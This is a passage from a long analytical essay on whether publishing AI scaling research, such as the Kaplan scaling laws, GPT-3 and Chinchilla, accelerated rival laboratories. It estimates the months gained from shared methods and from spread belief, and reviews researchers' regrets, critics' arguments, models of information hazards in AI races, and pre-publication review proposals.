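The usual reply is that such secrets don't last. Some leak, as GPT-4's design may have done, some leave with staff such as Mistral's founders, and competitors soon find others independently. Amodei himself supports the claim about rediscovery. He guessed that better methods were cutting the cost of a given level of performance about fourfold each year, compared with 1.68-fold in his team's published 2020 estimate. He also judged that, with the same methods, matching DeepSeek-V3 would take about half the compute of the leading American models from the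 year before. Combined with the normal trend, this meant DeepSeek-V3 should have cost about an eighth as much to train, and he thought its real cost was no lower than that. He predicted that American companies would make the same savings without copying DeepSeek.

Amodei had inside knowledge of one leading laboratory, but he also ran a DeepSeek competitor and was arguing for stricter export controls. He didn't list the methods Anthropic had already found, so outsiders can't check how many of DeepSeek's methods were new to Anthropic. Rediscovery can also be slow, as it was with the mistake in Kaplan's formulas.

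Companies can also progress at a similar overall pace without finding the same things. Two laboratories could each cut their costs fourfold in a year through largely different improvements. If both published, each could add the other's methods to its own, and both would move faster than if they had kept them secret, even though neither had been behind.

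## Comparing the two hazards in months gained

A published method reduces the compute a laboratory needs, while a published result may lead it to start building sooner. Both effects can be expressed as months gained compared with not publishing. This requires converting a method's compute multiplier into time and estimating how much earlier a laboratory committed its money because of a result.

### Converting a multiplier into months

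Suppose the compute behind the largest training runs grows by a factor of g every year. A developer that starts with C₀ then has C₀ × g^t after t years. A method with a multiplier of m makes this compute as useful as m × C₀ × g^t would be without the method. A developer that lacks the method has to wait until growth supplies the extra factor of m, which takes ln m / ln g years. Therefore:

months gained = 12 × ln m / ln g

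The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that training compute for the most compute-intensive models grows about fivefold a year. At that rate, a multiplier of 3 is equivalent to 12 × ln 3 / ln 5, or about 8 months of growth, and a multiplier of 2 to about 5 months.

| Multiplier (m) | Months if g = 3 | Months if g = 5 | Months if g = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
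| 2 | 7.6 | 5.2 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 12.0 | 8.2 | 5.7 |
| 4 | 15.1 | 10.3 | 7.2 |
| 10 | 25.2 | 17.2 | 12.0 |

The formula assumes that nobody else finds the method in the meantime. The true gain is the smaller of the formula's figure and the time left until rediscovery.

The formula also treats compute as the only thing that improves. If other methods cut the compute needed for a given result threefold a year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year rather than fivefold, and a multiplier of 3 is worth only about 5 months. But for a developer that can't get more chips, waiting brings no extra compute, so a better method is worth more than the formula gives.

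Some methods have no multiplier at all. Megatron-LM, for example, saved engineers' time but didn't reduce the arithmetic needed to train a model.

### What the Chinchilla correction was worth

The Chinchilla paper suits the formula well, because its main advice was a better way to divide the same compute. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, calculated that switching from Kaplan's split to Chinchilla's gave a multiplier of 1.75 at GPT-2's scale and 4 at PaLM's. If compute grows fivefold a year, these multipliers equal about 4 and 10 months of growth. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, put the multiplier at 3.7 for a budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which they considered representative of notable models in 2023.

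For GPT-3's larger budget, the answer depends on two choices. The first is whether to start from the split OpenAI used or the one its formulas gave. As Gundlach and colleagues reconstruct them, Kaplan's formulas would have given GPT-3 about 510 billion parameters and only 100 billion training tokens, so OpenAI had already departed from its own advice. The second is whether to use DeepMind's original loss formula or Besiroglu and colleagues' corrected version. Gundlach and colleagues used the original with its rounded exponents, which exaggerates the harm of training on too little text.

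| Split before the correction | Loss formula | Multiplier | Months if g = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 as OpenAI built it | Corrected | 1.6 | 4 |
| GPT-3 as OpenAI built it | Original | 3.0 | 8 |
| Kaplan's formulas at GPT-3's compute | Corrected | 5.5 | 13 |
| Kaplan's formulas at GPT-3's compute | Original | 11 | 18 |

The same piece of advice is therefore worth between 4 and 18 months. The lower figures deserve more weight because the corrected formula is better and real models are a better starting point than hypothetical ones. By the same formula, the advice would have been worth about 5 months for Gopher and 8 for Megatron-Turing NLG. Four to eight months is a reasonable estimate for laboratories that trained oversized models. The chance that they would have found the mistake themselves probably doesn't reduce this estimate much, since the mistake had stood in public for more than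 two years.

### A larger gain from an older paper

Gundlach and colleagues are also the best source on how much of the total progress came from a few large changes. They estimated that, at 2023 levels of compute, language-model training had become about 3,360 times more efficient than with an LSTM, the standard type of network before the Transformer. Moving from LSTMs to Transformers trained with Kaplan's split accounts for a factor of 352, moving to Chinchilla's split for 3.7, and everything else they included for 2.6. Because these factors multiply, the natural way to divide the credit is by their logarithms. The first two changes then account for 88 per cent of the gain, with 72 points from the Transformer and only 16 from Chinchilla.

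A factor of 352 converts to about 44 months under the formula, far more than any other figure in this comparison, but it depends on extrapolating by roughly five orders of magnitude. The researchers trained Transformers with at most 29 million parameters and LSTMs with at most 20.5 million, over three days on eight graphics processors. They found that the part of the loss that training can remove fell as C^−0.093 for Transformers and as C^−0.067 for LSTMs, where C is compute, so the Transformers' advantage grows with scale. Narrowing the gap between the exponents by a quarter cuts the total gain from 3,360 to 485, and widening it by a quarter raises the gain to 35,860, even if the fitted lines stay fixed at the low end of the experiments.

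Ho and colleagues had reached a much smaller figure for the Transformer. They fitted a statistical model to the published results of 231 language models, assuming that the Transformer lowers the loss by the same proportion at every scale. For a budget of 10²² FLOP, they estimated a multiplier of 6.6 (95 per cent interval 3.2 to 28.2), equivalent to about 14 months. The two studies' estimates differ by a factor of more than 50.

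Even the smaller figure suggests that publishing a method can matter a great deal. But Google researchers published the Transformer in 2017, and every laboratory in the disputes of 2020 to 2022 was already using it. A multiplier compares a method with an alternative, and the relevant alternative is whatever the reader was using before. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts Transformers. The models' efficiency advantage grows by 63 per cent a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at a factor of two when measured against ordinary modern Transformers.

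The remaining factor of 2.6 covers mixture-of-experts designs and four refinements to the Transformer since 2017. This is about 9 per cent a year over the eleven years the study covers, as *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calculates, and is worth only about 7 months in total. But the experiments left out improvements in training data, which may be the largest omission. Patel and Han (2026), in *pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared published model designs from GPT-2 to OLMo-2 with published text collections from the same period. Most of the progress between 2019 and 2024 seemed to come from better data, though they call this a naive reading of their result. If it is even partly right, a report like DeepSeek's, which describes architecture in detail but data only vaguely, leaves out much of what a competitor would want.

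### A year of better methods

Estimates of how fast methods improve overall have moved further apart since 2024. Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023 (95 per cent interval about 5 to 14 months), or fell roughly 2.8-fold a year. If compute grows fivefold a year, a year of such progress is worth about 8 months of compute growth.

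Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks into a single capability score and put the yearly gain from better methods at about sixfold, or 13 months. They first used Meta's Llama models to estimate how much the score rises with compute when the method stays the same, then attributed the rest of the improvement at the frontier to better methods. The result varies widely with the Llama family used in the first step. The original Llama family implies a yearly gain of fivefold, Llama 2 fourfold and Llama 3.1 twentyfold, and the full range is 1-fold to 50-fold.

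*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) comes from the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. It tracks the least compute that any developer had needed to reach a given score between 2023 and 2025. This fell by a median of 16-fold a year and a weighted average of 60-fold, or 21 and 31 months gained respectively. The author expected a fall of about 20-fold the following year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 200.

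These figures partly measure different things. MIRI's concerns how cheaply a follower can reach a level that someone else has already reached, and it includes the training that comes after the model has learned to predict text. Ho and colleagues' 2024 study covered only the initial training. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post, points out that even among estimates that agree on three- or fourfold a year, some measure the compute for training a model and others the compute for running it. Epoch AI's *the least understood driver of ai progress* adds that relaxing some common assumptions could change some estimates nearly tenfold.

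These rates don't measure the effect of publication, because they include methods that developers kept secret as well as those they shared. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) tries to separate the two. Over the period it covers, shared improvements made training 7.5 times more efficient, a gain of about 15 months. Some developers still needed up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same capability, so a lot of know-how apparently did not spread. Compute at the frontier grew by a factor of nearly 5,000 over the same period, and publication may have contributed to that growth too, by persuading people to pay for it.

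### Months gained through belief

Cottier estimates that GPT-3 sped up Google and DeepMind by six months, with an interval of 1 to 18 months. If compute grows fivefold a year, six months is equivalent to about 2.2 times as much compute, and the interval runs from 1.1 to 11 times. This range covers every estimate for the Chinchilla correction, so these numbers don't clearly show whether the belief in scaling that GPT-3 spread or the method that DeepMind published saved more time.

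Cottier's six-month figure covers everything that rivals learned from GPT-3, and the January 2020 curves were only one part of that evidence, so six months is at best an upper bound for the scaling-law paper alone. Because the figure is a central guess, a cautious reader might use 18 months as the upper bound instead. The estimate also excludes any influence the paper had before May 2020, although nobody has found a case of it.

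A single figure in months can't describe the effect of a result that persuades funders to raise their spending faster every year, because the number of months gained keeps growing. Suppose that compute would have grown fourfold a year, and that a demonstration raises this to fivefold. A level of compute that takes three years to reach at the faster rate would take almost six months longer at the slower one, and a level that takes five years would take almost ten months longer. No one knows whether GPT-3 changed the long-run growth rate or only brought forward spending that was about to happen.

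### Who gains, and for how long

A convincing result matters most to those who have money but doubt the method, and its effect is hard to reverse. If OpenAI had shut down its API in August 2020, Google's executives would still have known what GPT-3 could do. But a laboratory needs persuading of each claim only once. A second model that confirms the value of scaling adds little for those who already accept it, whereas o1 provided new evidence about a different use of compute.

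The gains from methods can add up over many papers, though by less than their separate multipliers suggest. Gundlach and colleagues tested four refinements to the Transformer one at a time, and the results implied a combined multiplier of 3.55, worth about 9 months. Used together, the refinements gave a multiplier of 1.33, or about 2 months. Methods also go out of date, as Kaplan's advice on model size did after about two years.

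Developers that already want to build large models widely adopt each other's methods. Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen (2023), in *Who is leading in AI?*, recorded which innovations went into the ten largest publicly documented language models. Developers had adopted Google's innovations, such as the Transformer, most often, and OpenAI's about a third as often. By this measure OpenAI had a modest influence on its rivals, but the count doesn't include GPT-3's influence as a demonstration, which is the effect OpenAI's critics feared.

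Some methods help large developers more than small ones, as belief in scaling does. If a method's advantage grows with compute, the largest developer gains the most from reading about it. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a developer using only 10¹⁶ FLOP might have gained only 20-fold from all the progress they studied, compared with thousands-fold at the frontier.

| Case | What it showed | What was already known | Who acted | How soon |
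|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan scaling laws, January 2020 | Loss falls smoothly with scale; how to divide compute | Baidu's power laws; Rosenfeld's formula for model size and data | OpenAI, with GPT-3; no known outsider before GPT-3 | No known outside response in the first four months |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | One very large model can do many tasks; its design and main settings | Language models had been improving with size | DeepMind, whose project had already begun; Naver and others | Gopher trained after 7 months; HyperCLOVA announced after 12 |
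| Public essays, 2020 and 2024 | The next increase in scale is affordable and likely to pay | The research and GPT-3's results | Individual readers in 2020; investors in Aschenbrenner's fund in 2024 and 2025 | Days for one reader; over $1.5 billion in the fund after 14 months |
| Chinchilla, March 2022 | About 20 training tokens per parameter | Scaling works; Kaplan's different split | Meta, then DeepSeek | 11 and 21 months |
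| GPT-4 and o1, March 2023 and September 2024 | Scores and compute curves, with little method | Scaling works; rivals had studied reasoning and reinforcement learning | Google, Anthropic and Meta after GPT-4; DeepSeek and Moonshot after o1 | 9 to 16 months; 4 months |
| Open recipes, 2019 to 2026 | Code, settings and engineering solutions | Scaling works, for most users; many of the component methods | Meta and AI21 with Megatron-LM; Moonshot with DeepSeek-V3's design; Hugging Face and others with R1 | Weeks for the first substitutes for R1's data |

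The last column lists response times, which don't measure how much a publication accelerated progress. For instance, Meta took 11 months to publish a model based on Chinchilla's advice, but the advice may have accelerated progress by only 4 to 8 months.

### How belief and method multiply

A laboratory's effective compute is its compute budget multiplied by the efficiency of its methods. Believing that scaling works leads a laboratory to raise its budget, while a recipe for scaling makes its methods more efficient. If a demonstration persuades a laboratory to spend five times as much on compute, and a recipe doubles what it gets for the money, its effective compute increases tenfold.

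Suppose that a useful model needs 10²³ FLOP with the old method and that a sceptical laboratory is willing to pay for 10²². With the recipe alone, it can build the equivalent of a model trained with 2 × 10²² FLOP. If its budget never grows, it never reaches the goal, and the recipe saves it no time. If the laboratory instead sees only the demonstration and becomes willing to pay for 5 × 10²² FLOP, it is still short by a factor of two and needs another 5 months if its budget grows fivefold a year. With both, it can begin at once, so the recipe saves it 5 months once it has been persuaded.

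In practice, the dependence can be stronger, because some methods work better at large scale. Ho and colleagues' estimates imply that following DeepMind's Chinchilla paper gained a developer about 4 months at GPT-2's scale and 10 months at PaLM's. A developer that spent more because of GPT-3 therefore also gained more from the Chinchilla paper. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme version, in which better algorithms raise capabilities only if a developer has enough training compute to use them.

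Because belief and method depend on each other, the months gained from each can't be added to get a total. If a laboratory needed both the demonstration and the recipe to build its model, a historian who asks what would have happened without each one will credit each with the whole gain.

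## Regrets and defences

How many months a paper gained for rivals does not settle whether it should have been published. Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish, Dario Amodei and their co-authors are not known to have publicly regretted or defended publishing the 2020 scaling-law paper. The same is true of Jordan Hoffmann, Laurent Sifre, Arthur Mensch and their co-authors on the Chinchilla paper, although a remark in a little-known talk or a French interview could easily have been missed.

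### What the scaling-law authors have said

Amodei has described keeping an early version of the idea to himself. In 2017 he wrote a memo called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", which held that clever techniques matter much less than a few basic ingredients. He recalled seven of them in Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), including raw compute, the quantity and breadth of the data, the length of training and a training goal that can keep scaling. In August 2023 he said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that he had shown the memo to only a few people, and some other documents to almost no one. His role model was the physicist Leo Szilard, who made early discoveries about nuclear energy, kept them secret and gave a patent to the British Admiralty.

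Amodei once thought that even the bare claim that scale would be enough was worth keeping secret. About three years later, he co-wrote a paper that published a version of that claim for language models, with numbers. He didn't explain the change in either interview. By 2020 other groups had published much of the evidence, and Amodei says that as late as 2019 he gave the idea only a 50% chance of being right. He also told the podcast that comparing AI with the Manhattan Project might be a delusion of grandeur.

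When Dario Amodei talks about his time at OpenAI, he usually takes credit for the work on scaling. In Fortune's "Anthropic's CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI" (2023), he describes his group as among the first believers in scaling, and he told the Council on Foreign Relations much the same. Anthropic's "Core Views on AI Safety" (March 2023) adds that the scaling laws helped to justify training GPT-3.

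Amodei has denied responsibility for a later acceleration. In Metacast's machine transcript of the 2023 interview, *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, he says "we didn't cause that" about events in late 2022 and early 2023, and suggests that Google's reaction might be ten times more important than anything else. He seems to mean that Anthropic didn't cause the rush after ChatGPT, so the denial doesn't cover the 2020 paper.

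The statement most useful to the critics comes from a policy paper, *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022). It says that developers can predict a large model's overall loss but not its specific abilities, and that this predictability, together with the appearance of useful capabilities, "drives rapid development" of such models. The co-authors at Anthropic included Kaplan, McCandlish, Amodei and Tom Brown, as well as Andy Jones, who had asked in 2020 whether GPT-3 revealed an overhang. Several of the people who had published the scaling laws two years earlier thus accepted one of their critics' main premises. The paper makes suggestions for developers and policymakers but does not conclude that the laws should have been kept secret.

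### Sutskever's regret over openness

Ilya Sutskever, a co-author of the GPT-3 paper, did express regret, but about open-sourcing. In March 2023 The Verge asked him why OpenAI no longer shared its research as it once had. "We were wrong," he said, arguing that it makes no sense to open-source a technology that will one day be extremely powerful. The interview came just after OpenAI had published GPT-4's test scores and an account of how well it had predicted them.

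Almost from the start, Sutskever had expected OpenAI to become less open. In an email of January 2016, which OpenAI released in 2024 during its dispute with Elon Musk, he wrote that it would be "totally OK to not share the science" as the company got closer to building AI. He was responding to an article about a sudden jump in AI's abilities, and argued that if safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous group with plenty of hardware to build the unsafe kind. He thought sharing everything was still the right strategy at the time because it helped with recruitment.

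The group he imagined already has the chips and the will to build advanced AI, and lacks only the method. His argument is therefore against showing how to build it, and has little to do with publishing a loss curve or a demonstration. Neither statement suggests that he regretted convincing the world that scaling works.

### The opponents of publication

Others objected to spreading the belief that scaling works. One critic, writing on a forum after ChatGPT's release, argued that doing anything that might have convinced more people of the scaling hypothesis while it was still a secret had been extremely risky and very unethical. Even an impressive side project could have convinced people, so the critic had urged them not to work on AI at all. The critic dropped this advice once the secret was out and an arms race had begun, but still thought it was probably bad to work on capabilities at the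 leading laboratories.

This reversal makes sense, because showing that scaling works does no further harm once everyone who matters believes it. But the critic's account of events weakens the case against the early papers. In that account, the proof had been public for years before ChatGPT convinced Meta's researchers. If so, the papers had not given the secret away. Meta is also a poor example of a company that was convinced late, since it had released OPT-175B six months before ChatGPT.

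Connor Leahy, who blamed the GPT-3 paper for nearly all the harm from GPT-3, has both released and withheld work of his own. As a student in 2019, he made a copy of GPT-2 but decided not to release the full-size version. The next year he helped found EleutherAI. Some of its members reportedly held back from a full replication of GPT-3, but the group also lacked the chips for one, so it is hard to say whether their restraint made any difference. In 2022 Leahy co-founded Conjecture, an AI safety company with a written policy for restricting hazardous information.

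Anthropic adopted a rule that covers both results and methods. According to "Core Views on AI Safety", it generally doesn't publish research that makes models more capable, because it doesn't want to speed up progress, and it tries to be careful about demonstrating new capabilities even when it publishes nothing. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and set off the kind of rush Anthropic had wanted to avoid. Some observers suspected that OpenAI's staff had heard about Claude by then, though nobody has shown this.

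A company that sells its models would find such a rule difficult to follow, since every product is a demonstration. Its executives also give interviews. In 2026 Amodei told Patel that Anthropic was seeing steady gains from more reinforcement learning across many kinds of task, as other companies had reported for mathematics contests. He gave no units or training details, so a competitor could learn from his remark where to invest but not how to get the same gains.

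By 2026 some critics wanted the law to restrict the publication of new learning algorithms. They were responding to *AI 2040*, a scenario co-written by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, in which governments regulate large computing clusters but require AI research to be public. One critic feared that researchers communicating freely would discover an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, which would make controls on clusters useless. The critic proposed security clearances for people with advanced knowledge of AI and criminal penalties for passing it on, and cited as a precedent the American limits, dating from the Second World War, on publishing sensitive military radar research.

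This proposal is mainly about methods. An algorithm that needed little enough compute would be more dangerous to publish than any demonstration, because it would help thousands of groups that could never pay for a large training run. It is uncertain whether such an algorithm could exist. Gundlach and colleagues found that most past improvements depended on scale, but that is weak evidence about a new kind of algorithm. Kokotajlo replied that restricting speech would probably make it harder for the public to assess AI's risks. His scenario relies partly on openness to slow the search for algorithms, since companies have less reason to look for discoveries they can't keep to themselves. The critic also conceded that if the United States hid its research from other countries, they would invest more in their own.

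### Whether others would have found it anyway

The usual defence of a publication is that somebody else would soon have made the same discovery. Amodei used similar reasoning about the Manhattan Project on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He said that with the Nazis as the enemy, he didn't see much choice but to help build the bomb if it was possible, because somebody would probably build it within ten years or so.

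The defence that others would soon have made the same discovery limits the benefits of publishing AI research as much as the harm. If a paper did little to accelerate the field because rediscovery was only months away, it also gave months rather than years of early warning to governments and safety researchers.

The defence is fairly strong for the basic scaling curves, which Baidu's researchers and Rosenfeld's group had largely anticipated. It is weaker for the Chinchilla correction, because Kaplan's mistake had gone publicly uncorrected for two years, and for o1, because Moonshot had set a similar idea aside until OpenAI's announcement.

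### Early warning and compute thresholds

A published trend can also help people prepare for more capable models. Governments have since used training compute to decide which models need closer attention. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. Such thresholds make sense only if more compute tends to produce more capable models, so officials had to know that scaling works to write them, but they didn't need a training recipe.

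Better training recipes make compute thresholds less reliable. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the formula C ≈ 6ND, nearly four times the European threshold. DeepSeek-V3 did better than Llama in most of DeepSeek's own tests, with only a third of the threshold compute. The European Commission can designate such a model on other grounds, but the threshold alone would not cover it. The early-warning argument therefore supports showing that scaling works, but if anything counts against showing how to get the same result with less compute.

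It is unclear how much the early papers contributed to these laws, because officials could try ChatGPT and GPT-4 for themselves by the time they acted.

People can also draw the wrong conclusion from a published trend. *AI and compute*, OpenAI's 2018 post, put the doubling time for the largest training runs at 3.4 months. Some readers calculated that a single run would cost about a trillion dollars by 2025, decided the trend could not last that long, and expected AI to stagnate unless AGI arrived first. Doubling every 3.4 months for seven years would multiply compute about 27 million times. The true doubling time was probably between 6 and 10 months, which would multiply compute by about 340 to 16,000 over the same period. Growth at that rate was much easier to sustain, so the published trend gave these readers a poor reason to relax.

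A laboratory could have warned governments and safety researchers privately instead of publishing. Fewer competitors would have learned that scaling works, but outsiders couldn't have checked the claim, and few officials in 2020 would have known how to respond to a loss curve.

Epoch AI answered a similar objection in 2022. A forum user noted that *The Economist* had covered Epoch's research in an article titled "The blessings of scale", and asked how Epoch weighed the risk of getting people excited about larger models. A staff member replied that talking about scaling was unlikely to make large companies invest much more, because they already had huge incentives. The staff member also thought people in AI safety had become too reluctant to discuss such topics openly.

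Any employee of Epoch AI could object to a planned publication, and the organisation would hold it back if the harm seemed to outweigh the benefit. The staff member recalled three in-depth discussions of such objections, none of which led to a substantive change. On at least three other occasions, Epoch AI dropped a project or removed information, partly to avoid drawing attention to a topic.

The essays of 2020 led to little investment, which supports Epoch AI's answer. But large companies had huge incentives in 2020 too, and most didn't act until GPT-3 or ChatGPT convinced them. The answer was more convincing in 2022, when several companies had already built models of GPT-3's size.

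### Gradual scaling and the overhang

In OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond" (February 2023), Sam Altman gave a different reason for moving early. He argued that if AGI comes sooner, less unused compute will have built up, so progress is likely to be more gradual and people will have more time to adapt. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Gwern writes that developers could later make up for delays caused by economic factors, because hardware would keep improving in the meantime and create an overhang. If both are right, keeping the scaling laws secret would have postponed progress and then made it more sudden.

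The size of the jump depends on what accumulates during the delay. Suppose secrecy holds everyone back for three years, during which the largest training runs would otherwise have grown fivefold a year, or 125-fold in total. If a dollar buys 40 per cent more compute each year, the same budget would buy only about 2.7 times as much after three years. To catch up at once, developers would also have to spend about 46 times as much, and manufacturers would need to have enough chips ready.

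If people hadn't believed in scaling, companies would probably have built fewer advanced chips, because demand for AI is a large part of what makes it worth producing so many. OpenAI has also undercut its own argument about compute building up for a later jump. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in February 2024 that Sam Altman was trying to raise trillions of dollars to expand chip production, which would increase the amount of compute available for such a jump.

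Methods can accumulate too. If researchers keep publishing better ways to train models while hardly anyone believes in scale, the first company to change its mind can use them all immediately. The overhang argument is therefore a reason to demonstrate early that scaling works, but not to publish methods before that demonstration.

### Openness and the spread of power

Arthur Mensch, one of the Chinchilla paper's joint first authors, has defended openness as head of Mistral AI. When the company released its first model in September 2023, it let anyone download the weights and presented open models as an alternative to an emerging oligopoly in AI. Mensch did not apply this defence of releasing models to DeepMind's decision to publish the Chinchilla paper.

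One argument for openness is that a few companies will gain too much power if only they can build or examine advanced AI. This can justify sharing methods and models, but not merely announcing impressive results. OpenAI's plots for o1 gave outsiders no new abilities, and may have strengthened the company by attracting customers and investors. Mistral itself shared selectively. It disclosed little about the data behind its first model, and in February 2024 it offered a much stronger one, Mistral Large, only as a service.

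Publishing how to scale spreads power mainly among organisations that can afford the compute. Even so, it matters whether three companies or ten have the necessary knowledge, especially to governments that don't want to depend on American suppliers. The drawback is that more companies then have to agree before anyone can slow down.

### When public results make a race more dangerous

Another defence of publishing is that secrecy favours whoever is ahead, even if the leader is the least careful laboratory. Regulators and more careful competitors can't respond to a lead they don't know about. But a laboratory may take more risks when it learns how close its rivals are.

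Emery-Xu and colleagues model this trade-off in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Each competitor has to choose between making its technology safer and improving its chance of winning, and a disaster would harm all of them. The researchers compare what happens when competitors know nobody's capabilities, only their own, or everyone's.

Making capabilities public has two opposite effects. Competitors who learn that they are far apart have less reason to neglect safety, because the leader can be careful without losing its lead and the others have little chance of catching up. Competitors who learn that they are close may give up safety measures to get ahead. Which effect is stronger depends on how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small lead improves the chance of winning. Armstrong and colleagues had found with an earlier model that public information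 is more dangerous than private information. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that this holds only when the race is highly decisive. In less decisive races, the first effect is stronger and public knowledge makes everyone better off.

Whether a laboratory runs safety tests can depend on how much a lead improves its chance of winning. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a laboratory is one month ahead and is considering three months of tests, which would put it two months behind. If even a small lead almost guarantees victory, the tests would turn a near-certain win into a near-certain loss, so the laboratory has a strong reason to skip them once it knows how close its rival is. If each month of lead changes its chance of winning by only two percentage points, the tests lower that chance from 52 to 46 per cent, and it may well run them.

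AI companies that can all sell their products are probably in a less decisive race than companies that expect whoever builds AGI first to gain a permanent advantage. The model depends on how the competitors themselves see the prize, so the same announcement could calm one group of executives and alarm another.

The model applies better to GPT-4's test scores, or to OpenAI's 2026 figures on automated research, than to the publications of 2020, because it assumes that the competitors are already racing and know what they are racing to build. GPT-3 also showed some companies that there was a race worth entering. Such a demonstration may increase the danger even if knowing who is ahead would reduce it.

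Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that a race is more dangerous when the losers' carelessness affects safety more, relative to the winner's. They did not apply this to publishing methods, but the connection is plausible. A company that loses the race can still build a powerful system if it has a good enough published recipe, and its mistakes may then affect everyone.

Public information can also have mixed effects on a slowdown. *Racing to Ruin*, a 2026 paper that Clark summarises in *Import AI 468*, models two companies whose technology becomes more likely to cause a permanent disaster as they develop it. Each would like the other to stop first. A company that can quickly detect whether its rival has stopped can more safely stop first and hope that the rival follows. But it also loses less by waiting for the rival to stop, so at intermediate levels of trust, a little more transparency can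 prevent an early stop. Transparency helps again once detection is fast enough. If trust is very low, both companies continue until the disaster happens.

For this purpose, the companies need to know how advanced their rivals' systems are and whether development has stopped. They don't need each other's training methods, so a transparency rule could require them to disclose results but let them keep most of their methods private.

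### Review before publication

Before the disputes over scaling began, many researchers supported some kind of review. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. The survey received 524 responses in September and October 2019, a response rate of 17 per cent. Of the respondents, 59 per cent agreed that research institutions should discuss the ethical implications of work before publishing it, though only 20 per cent agreed strongly.

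Eighty-four per cent of respondents said that researchers must always share high-level descriptions of their methods, but only 22 per cent said the same about trained models. Respondents also thought that researchers should almost always share results and detailed methods, and that sharing code and training data should be encouraged but not required.

Leahy and others, who thought the GPT-3 paper was more dangerous than the model, had nearly the opposite priorities. The respondents' preferences make sense if the main risk is misuse, but following them would offer little protection if the main risk is that a striking result starts a race. The survey did not cover races, and it took place before GPT-3, so researchers' opinions may have changed since.

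More recently, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposed a "disclosure ladder" that researchers could use to withhold information without losing all accountability. The ladder separates evidence for a claim from information that would give others a dangerous or commercially valuable capability. Navaie designed it for claims about AI safety. The last column of the table shows how it might have applied to the 2020 scaling-law paper.

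| Level | What researchers release | The scaling laws in January 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| L0, public | Code, data where the law allows, tests and overall results | The paper, with its code |
| L1, public with redactions | The same, without sensitive details, and a record of the reasons | The loss curves, without the advice on model and batch size |
| L2, controlled access | Sensitive material for approved outsiders only | The full formulas for a few independent researchers |
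| L3, delayed release | A notice now and the material later | A notice that OpenAI was withholding results on scaling |

Navaie compares this with the drug industry, where companies publish trial plans and side effects but not how they make the drug. The comparison works fairly well for training recipes, because an outside group could confirm that a model performs as its developer claims without learning how to build one.

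It works less well for results. At level L1, OpenAI would have kept its advice to engineers private and published the curves, and rivals would still have learned from them that scaling works. Competitors also learn which approach to pursue from a successful drug trial, but the company that ran it usually holds a patent, and nobody can patent the fact that larger models are better.

Navaie also proposes that a committee approve each restriction. It would include someone independent of the study and, in most cases, an outside expert. Its members would have to describe who could misuse the material, estimate the likely harm and set a date or condition for reconsidering the decision. They would sign a public record of the restriction, and others could challenge it. OpenAI followed no such procedure for GPT-4 and decided alone what to disclose.

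The public record would make it harder for companies to disguise commercial secrecy as caution. But researchers would have to disclose that something exists and what kind of material they are withholding. That gives away fairly little about a training recipe, but with a discovery like the scaling laws, competitors could find the notice almost as convincing as the paper.
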